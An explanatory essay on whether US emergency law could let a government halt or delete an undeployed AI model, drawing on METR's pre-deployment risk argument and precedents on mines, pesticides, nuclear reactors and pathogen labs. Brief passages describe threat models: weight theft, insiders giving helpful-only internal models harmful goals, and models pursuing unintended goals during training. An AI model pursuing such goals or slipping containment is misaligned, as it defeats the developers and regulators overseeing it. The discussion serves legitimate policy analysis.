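# Whether an undeployed AI model can pose imminent harm

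## What is an undeployed model, and what would an emergency order do to it?

An undeployed AI model is one that its developer has built, or is still building, but has not made available to anyone outside the company. It may stay on the developer's servers for months before release, and some models are never released. An emergency order is a government order that binds a party before that party has had a full hearing. Officials use such orders to shut mines and seize spoiled food, and legislatures usually allow them only where the danger is imminent. Whether a government could issue one against an undeployed model depends on whether the model can pose imminent danger while the public cannot use it.

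### From training run to release

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights and has enough suitable computers can run the model.

A training run is the long computation that sets those numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, the model first learns from billions or trillions of examples in a stage called pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart from the last one if a run crashes. Each checkpoint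 is a complete set of weights that someone could load and run, so a model in development is a series of files.

Testing, or evaluation, means measuring what the model can do and how it behaves. Internal use means the developer's own staff or systems use the model. In a limited preview, the developer gives access to a few chosen outsiders. General release makes the model available to customers at large, either through an interface the developer controls or as weights anyone can download.

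These stages overlap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this remark as an example of the little that companies already make public. A company can therefore use a model for real work before its training has finished. A model in limited preview no longer counts as undeployed, because outsiders can use it. A model that outside testers examine before its release is a borderline case.

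Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) applies the term to a system that is working and producing value only within the organisation that made it. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy access to the same model. Their definition covers released models, which the narrower one excludes even though a company can give them far more freedom in-house than any customer gets. For an emergency order against an unreleased model, though, Kwon and Casper's definition fits better. Individual laws define deployment differently, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, found that the word "deploy" could in most cases cover more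 than public release.

### What an unreleased model can reach

A stored model is a file that cannot act on anything until someone loads it onto chips and gives it an input. It is still exposed to the people and programs that can access the storage.

A model in pre-training has almost as little reach, since its outputs go only to the software that scores them. Agentic training gives a model more reach because the model acts through tools. It writes a command, a computer executes it, and the model sees the result and tries again. What it can reach depends on containment, the technical limits meant to keep it away from outside systems. The same is largely true of a model under test. To find out what a model can do, testers often add what the *International AI Safety Report* calls scaffolding, extra software that lets the model plan and use tools, and a test of hacking ability needs a system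 to hack. If containment holds, the model can reach only a practice environment.

Internal use gives a model the widest reach. Kwon and Casper write that a developer may let a model read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including those the public version would refuse. Staff may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, so a careless or ill-intentioned employee could give it a harmful goal. Kwon and Casper also observe that an internal research system might be able to run code on the company's servers, even though a public chatbot built on the same weights cannot.

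### Hazard, risk and harm

Much confusion about unreleased models comes from failing to distinguish hazard, risk and harm. A hazard is something that could cause injury. Risk is how likely the injury is and how bad it would be. Harm is injury that has happened. A can of petrol in a garage is a hazard. The risk depends on how tightly the cap fits, whether there is a boiler next to the can and who has the key to the garage. If the petrol catches fire and burns someone's hand, the burn is the harm. Locking the garage lowers the risk but leaves the hazard unchanged.

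For a model, the hazard is mostly its dangerous capabilities, such as a measured skill at breaking into computer systems. Security, containment and rules for staff affect the risk that those capabilities will cause harm.

There is a good common-sense case for leaving unreleased models alone. The model may be hazardous, but nobody outside the developer can use it, so there is no route from the hazard to a victim. The developer knows who its employees are, controls the machines and can switch the model off. Release looks like the moment that matters, especially release of the weights, because no one can recall a file that strangers have downloaded. Much consumer regulation follows the same logic. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because the person most at risk is the buyer.

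The best-known challenge to this view is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published on 17 January 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At the time, companies' safety policies and much outside testing concentrated on checks before public release. METR granted that this made sense if AI resembled cars and toys, and it called such checks probably necessary. But it argued that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, can endanger people who are not customers. A thief could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, which METR thought might happen even during training. A check just before release comes too late for all of these. METR preferred to compare AI with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where governments demand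 strong security long before anyone puts a product into use.

The comparison is persuasive that routes to a victim exist, but less persuasive about how likely harm is. METR's essay described no incident and estimated no probabilities, and it conceded in a note that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. It showed that the customer is not the only possible victim, so an undeployed model is not necessarily harmless. A legislature that wants to allow emergency action needs more than that, because a route to harm can exist for years before anyone is harmed.

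### Acting first and hearing later

The US Constitution forbids governments to take a person's property without due process of law, and a company's control over its own model would very likely count as property. Ordinarily, the government gives notice, holds a hearing and makes a decision before an order takes effect. The emergency exception allows what LSU Law's *Emergency Decisionmaking* calls "action first, review later".

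In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out its standard test for how much procedure the government must provide before it acts. Officials had concluded that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled and had ended his benefits. He argued that they owed him an evidentiary hearing first. The Court held that judges should weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake (along with how much extra safeguards would help), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge because recipients already received the agency's reasons and could reply in writing before the cut-off, and back pay would repair an error. Most of the evidence also consisted of medical reports, X-rays and laboratory results, which an oral hearing would do little to improve. The hearing could therefore come after the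 cut-off, even though a final decision took more than a year from that point.

Eldridge's case was not an emergency, so the Constitution allows some hearings to come after the government acts even when there is no emergency. But the balance moves towards an earlier hearing for an AI developer. A halted training run leaves expensive chips idle and sets the company back against its rivals, and later payment cannot undo that. A mistake is also more likely than with a condition recorded on an X-ray, because the claim that a model will hurt someone is a forecast on which competent experts may differ.

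Urgency can shift the balance back toward acting before a hearing, because a hearing that ended after the injury occurred would protect only the developer. This is the main reason imminence is the usual condition for an emergency order. It also makes the speed of ordinary procedure important. An AI agency as slow as Social Security was in 1976 could still be hearing evidence about one model after the developer had trained its successor.

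The federal strip-mining statute builds this reasoning into law. Congress wrote it with disasters like the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood in mind. In that flood, a dam of mine waste collapsed in West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. If an inspection reveals a violation that creates immediate danger to the public, or significant and imminent environmental harm, the Secretary of the Interior must order the mining to stop at once. For a less threatening violation, the Secretary sends a notice with a deadline for fixing it. A company under a stop order can ask for temporary relief, which the Secretary must grant or refuse within five days. The order lapses after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site.

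The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this scheme in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). It restated the rule that some kind of hearing ordinarily comes first, but found that the stop orders fell within the emergency exception. A lower court had objected that inspectors issued one company three stop orders that were overturned on appeal. The justices read those reversals as evidence that the review procedure worked. Depending on the statute, "imminent" can mean that injury is about to happen, that injury is likely before ordinary procedure could stop it, or that a dangerous condition exists now.

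### The poultry in the cold store

An older case resembles that of a model on a server. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad, so that they could destroy it. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food on the spot and did not provide for a hearing. The company refused, saying the poultry was wholesome. It also argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would stay unchanged in cold storage for three months, which gave the city time to hold a hearing.

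This argument resembles the intuition that an undeployed model can wait because it is locked away. Justice Peckham, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), rejected the argument. He asked what would happen to the food in the meantime, and what security there was against its removal. The city would probably have to post a guard, which would cost money and "might not even then prove effectual". He left it largely to the legislature to decide whether the danger justified skipping a prior hearing. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food was unfit.

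The parallel helps a government most on the risk of theft. Anything in storage can be stolen if it is poorly guarded, and weights are easier to steal than poultry because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The parallel is weaker in other respects. Everyone agreed that eating rotten poultry makes people ill, and the company was keeping its stock to sell eventually. A developer may never intend to release a given model, and the parties would dispute how dangerous it would be in a thief's hands. Peckham also deferred to a legislature that had already acted, so an AI regulator could not rely on his reasoning without a statute that reaches unreleased models.

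Chicago's inspectors had another advantage, because the ordinance required them to enter any cold store at any time of day. Officials cannot issue an emergency order against a model they don't know exists, and Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026 that regulators had no reliable independent way to learn which AI systems a company was running internally. They contrasted this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site.

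### What the order would do

If an official knows about the model and has the power to act, she could order the developer to stop using it internally, which would cut off staff and automated systems from the model. This order would be the easiest to reverse, and METR accepts that stopping internal use removes the risks that come from that use. An order to halt training or testing would cut the model off from its tools, and the developer could later resume from a checkpoint.

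Neither order would reduce the risk of theft. METR points out that an existing model's weights remain worth stealing even if training stops for good. An order aimed at theft would have to cover the weight files, by requiring the developer to keep fewer copies, take them off the network or guard them better. At the extreme, it would require the developer to delete every copy, including the checkpoints.

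The breadth of the order matters too. When the company refused to hand over the 47 barrels, Chicago officials blocked all goods going in or out of the warehouse, which held about two million dollars' worth on an average day. The company's lawyer chose not to press the point, but Peckham remarked that this conduct seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". An order that froze a developer's entire business to contain one model would invite the same criticism.

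Deleting a model is the nearest equivalent to destroying the poultry, and it raises an argument that the warehouse company made and lost. The company's lawyer argued that destroying the barrels would destroy all evidence of their condition, so the owner could never prove the inspectors wrong. Peckham answered that the officials would bear the burden of proof in the later lawsuit. With a model, a court could take a middle course and keep one sealed copy for the hearing, but someone would have to guard it.

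## What does emergency law mean by imminent?

A judge reviewing an order to halt or delete an undeployed model would have to decide what "imminent" means in the statute behind the order, and that decision could settle the case. American legislators and judges have used the word in a strict sense, a middle sense and a loose one. Suppose a high brick wall stands beside a busy pavement. In the strict sense, near harm, the danger is imminent if the wall is toppling as people walk past, because the injury itself is about to happen. In the middle sense, harm before procedure ends, it is imminent if the wall will probably fall this winter and the city cannot finish a hearing before spring. In the loose sense, present risk, it is imminent if a crack could bring the wall down at some point in the next twenty years, because the dangerous condition exists now, though the injury may come much later.

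### Near harm

The strictest wording comes from a case about who may sue, the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). US federal courts hear only real disputes, so a person who sues over a future injury must show that it is imminent. The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke regularly with people abroad. In 2008 Congress had made it easier for the government to surveil foreigners outside the country, and the plaintiffs argued that officials were reasonably likely to intercept their conversations eventually.

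The justices threw the case out by five votes to four, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Justice Alito wrote that, for the plaintiffs to be injured, officials would have to target one of their contacts, rely on the 2008 law rather than some other power, persuade a special court to approve, succeed in intercepting the contact's communications, and catch a conversation in which a plaintiff took part. If each of these five steps had an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before it, all five would happen about one time in three, which is a real possibility but far from certain.

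The justices softened the rule in a footnote, acknowledging that they had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. Even so, *Clapper* is a poor guide to emergency orders, because a plaintiff who sues too early can usually sue again when the injury is closer, while an official who waits for certainty may act too late to prevent harm. Chicago's inspectors could not have met the *Clapper* standard in 1906, since nobody was about to eat the poultry. A claim that a thief will copy an unreleased model's weights, get them running and then hurt someone would probably fail too, because it depends on several uncertain steps.

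### Harm before procedure ends

When Congress writes emergency powers, it often lets officials act at once if serious harm is likely before the regular remedy can work. The statutes differ mainly in what that remedy is, and it can take anywhere from hours to years.

Mine safety law uses the shortest time frame for imminence. The Mine Act defines an imminent danger as any condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the operator can correct it. An inspector who finds such a danger orders the miners out, and they stay out until an inspector decides that the danger is gone. The Act also sets out a slower process, with notice and further investigation, for conditions that have "not yet resulted in an imminent danger". Congress therefore expected inspectors to find serious problems that did not justify clearing the mine immediately.

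The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 1974 that a mine area can hold an imminent danger even when no one is in it. Eastern Associated Coal had pulled its miners out of a dangerous area before the inspector issued his order, and it argued that an empty area could not hold an imminent danger. The court instead approved the Secretary of the Interior's test, under which a condition is an imminent danger if it would probably kill or seriously hurt a miner when normal mining went ahead before anyone fixed it. This makes sense, because a company that withdraws its miners voluntarily can also send them back.

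That ruling is useful to a government that wants to act against an unreleased model, because a developer that has locked its model away or cut it off from its tools can reverse that precaution at any time. But the phrase "normal mining" is hard to apply to AI. Normal work in a coal mine is well understood, while a court would have to guess at the normal use of a model whose developer has not decided what to do with it.

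The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission also requires an inspector who orders people out of a mine to expect an injury fairly soon. In 1990 an inspector issued an imminent-danger order at a Utah Power & Light mine because the drivers of diesel scoops, the low vehicles that load and carry coal, could not see well. The commission vacated the order in 1991 because it did not think it was enough that the drivers' poor view might lead to an accident at some future time.

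For workplaces in general, section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court to restrain a danger that is likely to kill or badly injure someone either "immediately" or before the Act's other enforcement procedures could remove it. The harm therefore doesn't have to be near if those procedures would take too long to prevent it. Ordinarily, an inspector issues a citation with a deadline for fixing the problem. An employer who contests the citation in good faith postpones that deadline until a review commission issues its final order. The same faulty scaffold might come down in a week if the employer accepts the citation, but stay up for a year or more if the employer contests it.

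### The year or two in *EDF v. EPA*

The fullest judicial account of the comparison comes from a case about two insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin. US law requires a company to register a pesticide before selling it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can cancel a registration through a long proceeding. It can also suspend the registration during that proceeding if necessary to prevent an imminent hazard. In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund, a nonprofit, asked EPA to do both. EPA started cancellation proceedings in March 1971 because there was a substantial question about the chemicals' safety, but it refused to suspend the registrations. Farmers mostly put the chemicals into the ground, where they did not spread far, and total use was falling.

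The group challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many disputes over agency decisions. The court's opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972) begins with the length of the cancellation process. If a manufacturer asked for an advisory committee, the committee could take up to 120 days to report. The head of EPA then had 90 days to decide, the manufacturer had 60 days to object and ask for a hearing, and a final order could follow up to 90 days after the hearing closed. Those periods total 360 days, excluding the hearing itself, and an appeal could add further delay.

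EPA's lawyers argued, as a fallback, that even if the chemicals were dangerous in the long run, they posed no serious danger in the short run and so were not an imminent hazard. Judge Leventhal accepted that this was logically possible, but he warned against reducing imminent hazard to "a concept of crisis". He wrote that it was enough if people were substantially likely to suffer serious harm during the year or two that the proceedings would realistically take.

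He also said that suspending a pesticide was more like a preliminary injunction, the order a judge makes after hearing both sides early in a lawsuit, than an order made within hours on one side's word. The agency had to make a preliminary assessment of the evidence and the probabilities. It did not have to resolve the science, and could rely on respectable authority even if other respectable scientists disagreed. The court was defending EPA's refusal to act, but the same reasoning would also protect a decision to suspend. This matters for AI because experts disagree about almost every forecast of harm.

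The judges did not order the suspension the environmental group wanted. They sent the matter back to EPA for a better explanation, because the agency had promised to weigh a pesticide's benefits against its dangers but had discussed only the dangers. They pointed out that EPA could suspend some uses and allow others, or cap the amount sold. EPA later suspended both chemicals. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975), the same court upheld that order and repeated that a substantial likelihood of serious harm to human health was enough to justify a suspension.

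Congress wrote a similar comparison into the pesticide statute later in 1972. Under the definition now in the U.S. Code, an imminent hazard exists when continued use of a pesticide "during the time required for cancellation proceeding" would likely have unreasonable adverse effects on the environment, a term that includes people. In 2024, EPA issued its first emergency suspension in nearly 40 years, for the weedkiller DCPA, citing harm to unborn children whose mothers had been exposed. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*, the agency must meet a heightened burden and show that the risks outweigh the benefits of continued use.

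Both episodes raise the question of when harm occurs. Cancer from a pesticide can appear decades after exposure, and a child harmed in the womb may show the effects years later. If the visible injury had to appear within the year or two of proceedings, EPA could rarely suspend a pesticide with such delayed effects. The sensible reading is that the harm occurs when the dose does its damage, because nobody can undo it afterwards. Similarly, a theft of model weights during the hearing could make the harm impossible to prevent, even if the thief waited three years to use them.

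The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, has the longest time frame for imminent harm. Section 7 lets EPA ask a federal court to seize an imminently hazardous chemical. A risk is imminent if the chemical is likely to cause serious or widespread injury before EPA can finish a rule that protects against it. Since 2016 the law has given EPA about three years to evaluate a chemical's risks and normally another two to complete a rule. Under a literal reading, an injury four years away could therefore be imminent. The section also covers injury from making a chemical, as well as from selling or using it, so EPA could act before the chemical is sold.

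### Measuring danger against T

All of these provisions fit one formula. Let T be the time ordinary procedure takes to get from notice to a binding order. A danger is imminent in the middle sense if the chance of serious harm within T is unacceptably high. Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends on both the danger and how fast the government can act.

If engineers put the wall's chance of collapsing at 1 per cent in any month, the chance that it collapses before a city completes its procedure is about 1.5 per cent if the procedure takes 45 days and about 21 per cent if it takes two years (1 − 0.99²⁴). If the law counted a danger as imminent when the chance of collapse before the procedure ended was at least one in ten, the wall would qualify in any city whose procedure took longer than about ten and a half months. Only the slower city could then act first and hold the hearing later,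 even though the wall's condition was the same in both.

No court has set a numerical threshold for "substantial likelihood," which leaves room for judgment. In pollution cases such as *Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl*, judges accepted a lower probability where the possible harm was graver. By the same reasoning, a wall that could fall on a school playground might meet the standard at a lower probability of collapse than a wall that could crush a parked car.

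The time needed for repair also matters. Suppose the wall is certain to fall in seven months, and rebuilding it takes six. A 45-day procedure would end long before the collapse but two weeks too late, because the builders would need to start within one month. It is therefore better to compare the time left before the harm with T plus the time the remedy takes. Switching off a model takes almost no time, but rebuilding the security around its weights could take months.

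This rule oddly gives slow agencies more emergency power than fast ones. An agency could benefit from its own delay, and a legislature that understaffed it would widen its power to act without a hearing. The regulated company can also lengthen the process by demanding every committee and appeal the law allows. Judge Leventhal partly dealt with this by referring to a "realistic projection" of the process, which would let a court disregard delay that the agency had invented. But much real delay is not deliberate, and people do face more danger while they wait for a slow government to act.

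Slow procedure also increases the harm from a mistaken emergency order. If the city wrongly closes the car park behind the wall, the owner loses 45 days of income in the fast city and two years in the slow one. A long T therefore cannot justify an emergency order by itself, because it increases the expected harm from both waiting and acting, and officials have to compare the two. Quick hearings after the order reduce the expected harm from acting without increasing the expected harm from waiting. The strip-mining statute, for example, sets a five-day limit for ruling on temporary relief.

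The formula fails where there is no ordinary procedure. If a government has no regular way to stop a company from running a dangerous model, T is infinite, and any danger that will ever cause harm counts as imminent. A legislature that wanted to use the middle sense for AI would have to create an ordinary procedure as well as an emergency one.

### Present risk

Waste law uses the loosest sense of "imminent." Section 7003 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main US statute on waste, lets EPA sue or issue orders when the storage, handling or disposal of waste may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Another section lets private citizens sue over the same kind of danger. Neither section makes imminence depend on how long a proceeding would take.

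In *Price v. United States Navy* (1994), a homeowner sued the Navy over contamination on her land. The federal appeals court for the western states said that harm did not have to be immediate, so long as the risk of it was present. In support, the judges quoted EPA's claim from the aldrin and dieldrin dispute that it could declare an imminent hazard "at any point in a chain of events" that might end in harm to the public. EPA had paired that claim with the question of whether the danger could continue while proceedings ran, but the judges left out this question of timing. The homeowner still lost, because she had not shown that the contamination was a substantial danger.

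Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court took up the same phrase in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). A restaurant company had found petroleum in the soil under its property, paid to remove it, and then sued the former owners for the money. The justices unanimously ruled that the statute did not allow this. They cited a dictionary definition under which an imminent danger threatens to occur immediately, which suggests that the harm itself must be near. But they also quoted with approval the statement in *Price* that the threat must be present now, although its impact may come later. They did not have to choose between these readings, because the soil was already clean and posed no imminent danger under either one.

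In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), two environmental groups sued a former owner of a chemical plant that had discharged mercury into the Penobscot River in Maine for years. The company relied on *Meghrig* to argue for a strict reading of "imminent". The federal appeals court for New England rejected that reading, holding that a reasonable prospect of serious harm was enough if the threat was near-term, even if the injury would come later. The judges gave the example of a carcinogen released today that may cause cancer in twenty years, which they regarded as a near-term threat.

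One objection is that this reading leaves "imminent" with little meaning, because almost every hazard is present now and might hurt someone eventually. If that were enough, Congress could have written only "substantial endangerment". The cracked wall that may stand for another twenty years would qualify, as would most old walls.

The judges had a partial answer. On their reading, "imminent" still excludes dangers that are over, which is why the restaurant company lost, and dangers that have not begun. "Substantial" excludes trivial or far-fetched risks, which is why the homeowner lost. They also relied on the words "may present", which Congress had chosen to guard against possibilities. I think this keeps "imminent" from being meaningless, but the limit on official action now comes mostly from "substantial", and "imminent" no longer gives an official any guidance on how long she can safely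 wait.

The waste cases also had a safeguard that emergency orders lack. All three were citizens' lawsuits, in which a judge heard both sides before ordering anything. The Maine case went to a full trial, after which the court ordered the company to pay for a scientific study of the river. A loose test of imminence does less harm when a hearing comes first and the remedy is a study. But EPA can issue its own orders under section 7003, which uses nearly the same words, so Congress did not limit the loose sense of "imminent" to court cases.

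For an undeployed model, present risk would be the easiest test to meet, because a measured ability to help with a serious attack exists today, whether or not anyone will use it. However, the carcinogen example is less helpful to a regulator than it looks, because the carcinogen was already in the environment and only the illness had yet to occur, while a model in a secure data centre has not been released.

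### The Michigan coal plant

The latest dispute over the limits of emergency powers concerns Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which uses the word "emergency" rather than "imminent". It lets the Department of Energy order a power plant to run during a war or an emergency, with or without notice or a hearing. According to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short crisis such as a hurricane or extreme cold. It issued 61 in the next two years.

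One of them kept open the J.H. Campbell plant, an old coal-fired station in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging to close and replace it, with the approval of the state regulator and the regional grid operator. On 23 May 2025, about a week before the closing date, the department ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. To justify its finding of an emergency, the Department of Energy (2025) cited the closure of other Michigan plants and a reliability forecast that the region faced an elevated risk of running short of power when demand was high or output low.

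Michigan sued, and its side argued that an emergency meant sudden, unexpected and imminent conditions. S&P Global reported that the government's lawyer told the judges that the Secretary of Energy did not have to wait for a blackout, and that Congress had left it to him to decide "how much risk is too much risk". Before the ruling, *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a series on the legal blog Notice & Comment, pointed out that permitting and building a power plant takes years, so once a blackout happens it is too late to save a plant that has closed.

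On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Michigan in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Under the ruling, the department must identify a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action, and action by the department in particular, because the states cannot or will not deal with it. The forecast it had cited fell far short of this standard. According to the National Law Review, the same forecast showed that the region had adequate resources for normal peak demand. The judges said the department had shown only a "mere possibility" of a shortfall, without specifying how severe or likely it would be, or when and where it would occur. The department had also argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. That fell even further outside the meaning of emergency, because ordinary planning routinely deals with such problems.

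The judges did not require the harm to be near, though. They gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that would suffer a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now. If the department had reason to believe that the state would not act in time, that could be an emergency today. As with the wall that takes six months to rebuild, what matters is when the last chance to prevent the harm runs out, which can be long before the harm itself.

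On this reading, the 2026 ruling is consistent with the same court's ruling on aldrin and dieldrin 54 years earlier. In both cases, the judges asked whether the regular process could deal with the danger in time. The process for the pesticides took a year or two while people were exposed, whereas the one for the power grid was already working and had approved the closure. The 2026 ruling is stricter about evidence, because an official must describe the harm with some precision before relying on it. A regulator who said only that a model "could be misused" would have the same problem as the Department of Energy.

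A regulator would also get less deference on what "imminent" means than EPA got in 1972, when judges gave it wide latitude to set its own approach to imminent hazard. The law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) points out that the Michigan case came after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress left "imminent" undefined, an AI agency could not count on courts accepting a regulation that stretched the word.

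The ruling could still be overturned, because the department has asked the full court to rehear the case. Mehta (2026), in *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*, reported in November that Michigan and the environmental groups were opposing the request. The plant is still open. Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, reported that the department issued its seventh order for Campbell on 13 November, two months after losing, and that the owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant running. The order that the judges struck down had expired more than a year before they ruled. A developer who had to halt a training run for 90 days could likewise win its case only after its competitors had released their next models.

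## When has a danger still under containment justified an emergency order?

The deteriorating nuclear plant in the Michigan ruling was hypothetical, but American regulators have issued real orders against hazards that were still contained. These orders are the nearest precedents for acting against an undeployed model, because officials had to judge, before anyone was hurt, what might escape. What they had to prove varied considerably between laws.

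### Five reactors and a faulty sum

In March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, closed five of them because of a mistake in a computer program. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the program to work out whether safety pipes would survive an earthquake. The reactors were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia.

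An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down at the same time, and each motion puts a load on the pipe's supports. The program added these loads with their signs, so loads in opposite directions offset each other. If the sideways motion produced a load of +10 and the vertical motion a load of −8, the program reported 2. Engineers can't rely on the loads to offset each other, so accepted methods ignore the signs and either add the sizes, which gives 18, or take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 12.8. An engineer who trusted the program could have fitted supports that were far too weak.

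Denton (1979), who ran the NRC's reactor office, found in his order for Surry 1 that an earthquake could do enough damage to compromise the plant's overlapping safety systems. He gave the owner 48 hours to put the reactor into cold shutdown. The owner had 20 days to answer and could ask for a hearing, but the reactor would stay off in the meantime. Denton had only to conclude that public health and safety required the shutdown and that it should take effect at once. The order does not use the word "imminent".

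He might well have lost under a test of imminence. According to the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, Denton had told Congress that each site had a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 of an earthquake stronger than the plant's design allowed for. Even at the higher figure, the chance of one during a five-month review is about 1 in 2,400. A smaller earthquake could overload a weak support, and the agency later estimated that a few supports and pipes at Beaver Valley might exceed their allowable loads in an earthquake that occurs once every few hundred years. Even at once in 200 years, the chance over five months is about 1 in 500, and a support can exceed its allowable load without breaking. The agency also warned that such estimates could vary by more than a factor of ten.

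The NRC acted on such low odds because a single earthquake could break the pipes that carried cooling water to the reactor and also disable the emergency cooling system meant for such a break. Two weeks after the orders, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The agency let some reactors from the same manufacturer run for several more weeks while their owners made changes, even though that accident, unlike the earthquake, had actually happened. It told Senator Hart that it had judged the risk from the faulty calculations to be at least as high as the risk of another Three Mile Island, because a repeat would need several failures in a particular sequence. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a single stolen administrator's password that let a thief both open the weight files and switch off the alarm.

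The error alone was not enough to close a plant. In a letter to Congress that June, the NRC (1979) reported that about two dozen reactors had used the faulty method in some form. Most of those with only a few affected pipe systems kept running while their owners redid the calculations. The NRC also explained why milder measures would not have helped at the five reactors that were shut down. Reducing a reactor's power would not have lowered the pressure in its pipes, nobody could forecast an earthquake, and extra staff could not strengthen a pipe support.

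The closures lasted longer than officials expected. In April, NRC official Kenneke (1979) estimated in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* that the first reactor might reopen around the end of that month and the last by early June if all went well. The order against Maine Yankee ended on 24 May and FitzPatrick's on 14 August, and Surry 1 got permission to run on 22 August. Replacement power for Maine Yankee cost about $450,000 a day, or roughly $32 million over ten weeks. The NRC had first believed that the plant's problem was extensive, but engineers eventually found the error in only 19 of its pipe lines. The fear was better founded at Beaver Valley, where the new calculations showed that six supports had to be changed and three shock absorbers added.

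Kenneke also observed that neither the agency's staff nor the owners were weighing the risk of running the plants against the cost of keeping them shut. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (Fort Myers News-Press, 1979) reported that the agency could not consider the economic effects of its safety decisions. An AI statute could also bar officials from considering economic effects, or it could follow the pesticide law and require them to weigh those effects against the risk.

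### The Army laboratory at Fort Detrick

The second precedent concerns germs held in a laboratory. An American laboratory must register with the government before it can hold "select agents", which are especially dangerous germs and toxins such as the bacterium that causes plague. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the register together. In July 2019 they suspended the registration of the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

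In May 2018 the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater failed, Army Times (2019) reported, and the laboratory switched to chemical treatment. Redacted CDC records show that the regulators suspended its registration, at least in part, that June, and later accepted its corrections. The laboratory then reported two breaches of containment, on 1 and 11 July 2019. On 12 July the regulators told it to stop work in the affected areas until it had found the cause. Their inspectors also found that staff had propped open a door while moving large amounts of hazardous waste, which could have drawn contaminated air into a space where people usually wore no respirators. The regulators suspended the whole registration from 18 July.

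The suspension lasted just over eight months. The regulators partly lifted it in November and restored the registration in full on 27 March 2020. According to the U.S. Army (2020), nobody was at risk and no infectious agent was found outside the containment areas. The Army was defending its own laboratory, and the details of the two breaches are redacted in the published CDC records, so outsiders cannot fully check its account. But nothing in the records indicates that anyone fell ill.

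The legal standard comes from a regulation and an enforcement policy, and only the policy mentions imminence. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, allows a suspension if a laboratory fails to meet the Federal Select Agent Program's requirements or if suspension is necessary for public health and safety. The programme's current enforcement policy, *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, is narrower. It provides for suspending the whole laboratory when a lapse presents an "imminent danger" to people, animals or plants, or to the security of the agents. A laboratory can appeal in writing, under the regulation in the eCFR's *Administrative review*, but only after it has been suspended.

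The phrase about the security of the agents would be useful to an AI regulator. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because their injury depended on a chain of uncertain steps. An official applying the pathogen policy has to show only the first step, that someone could soon get at the germs, and can leave open who would take them and what they would do next. The policy's examples of lapses that justify an immediate order to stop some of the work include a failed air filter and fewer than three physical barriers around the most dangerous agents, even if nothing has been stolen or leaked.

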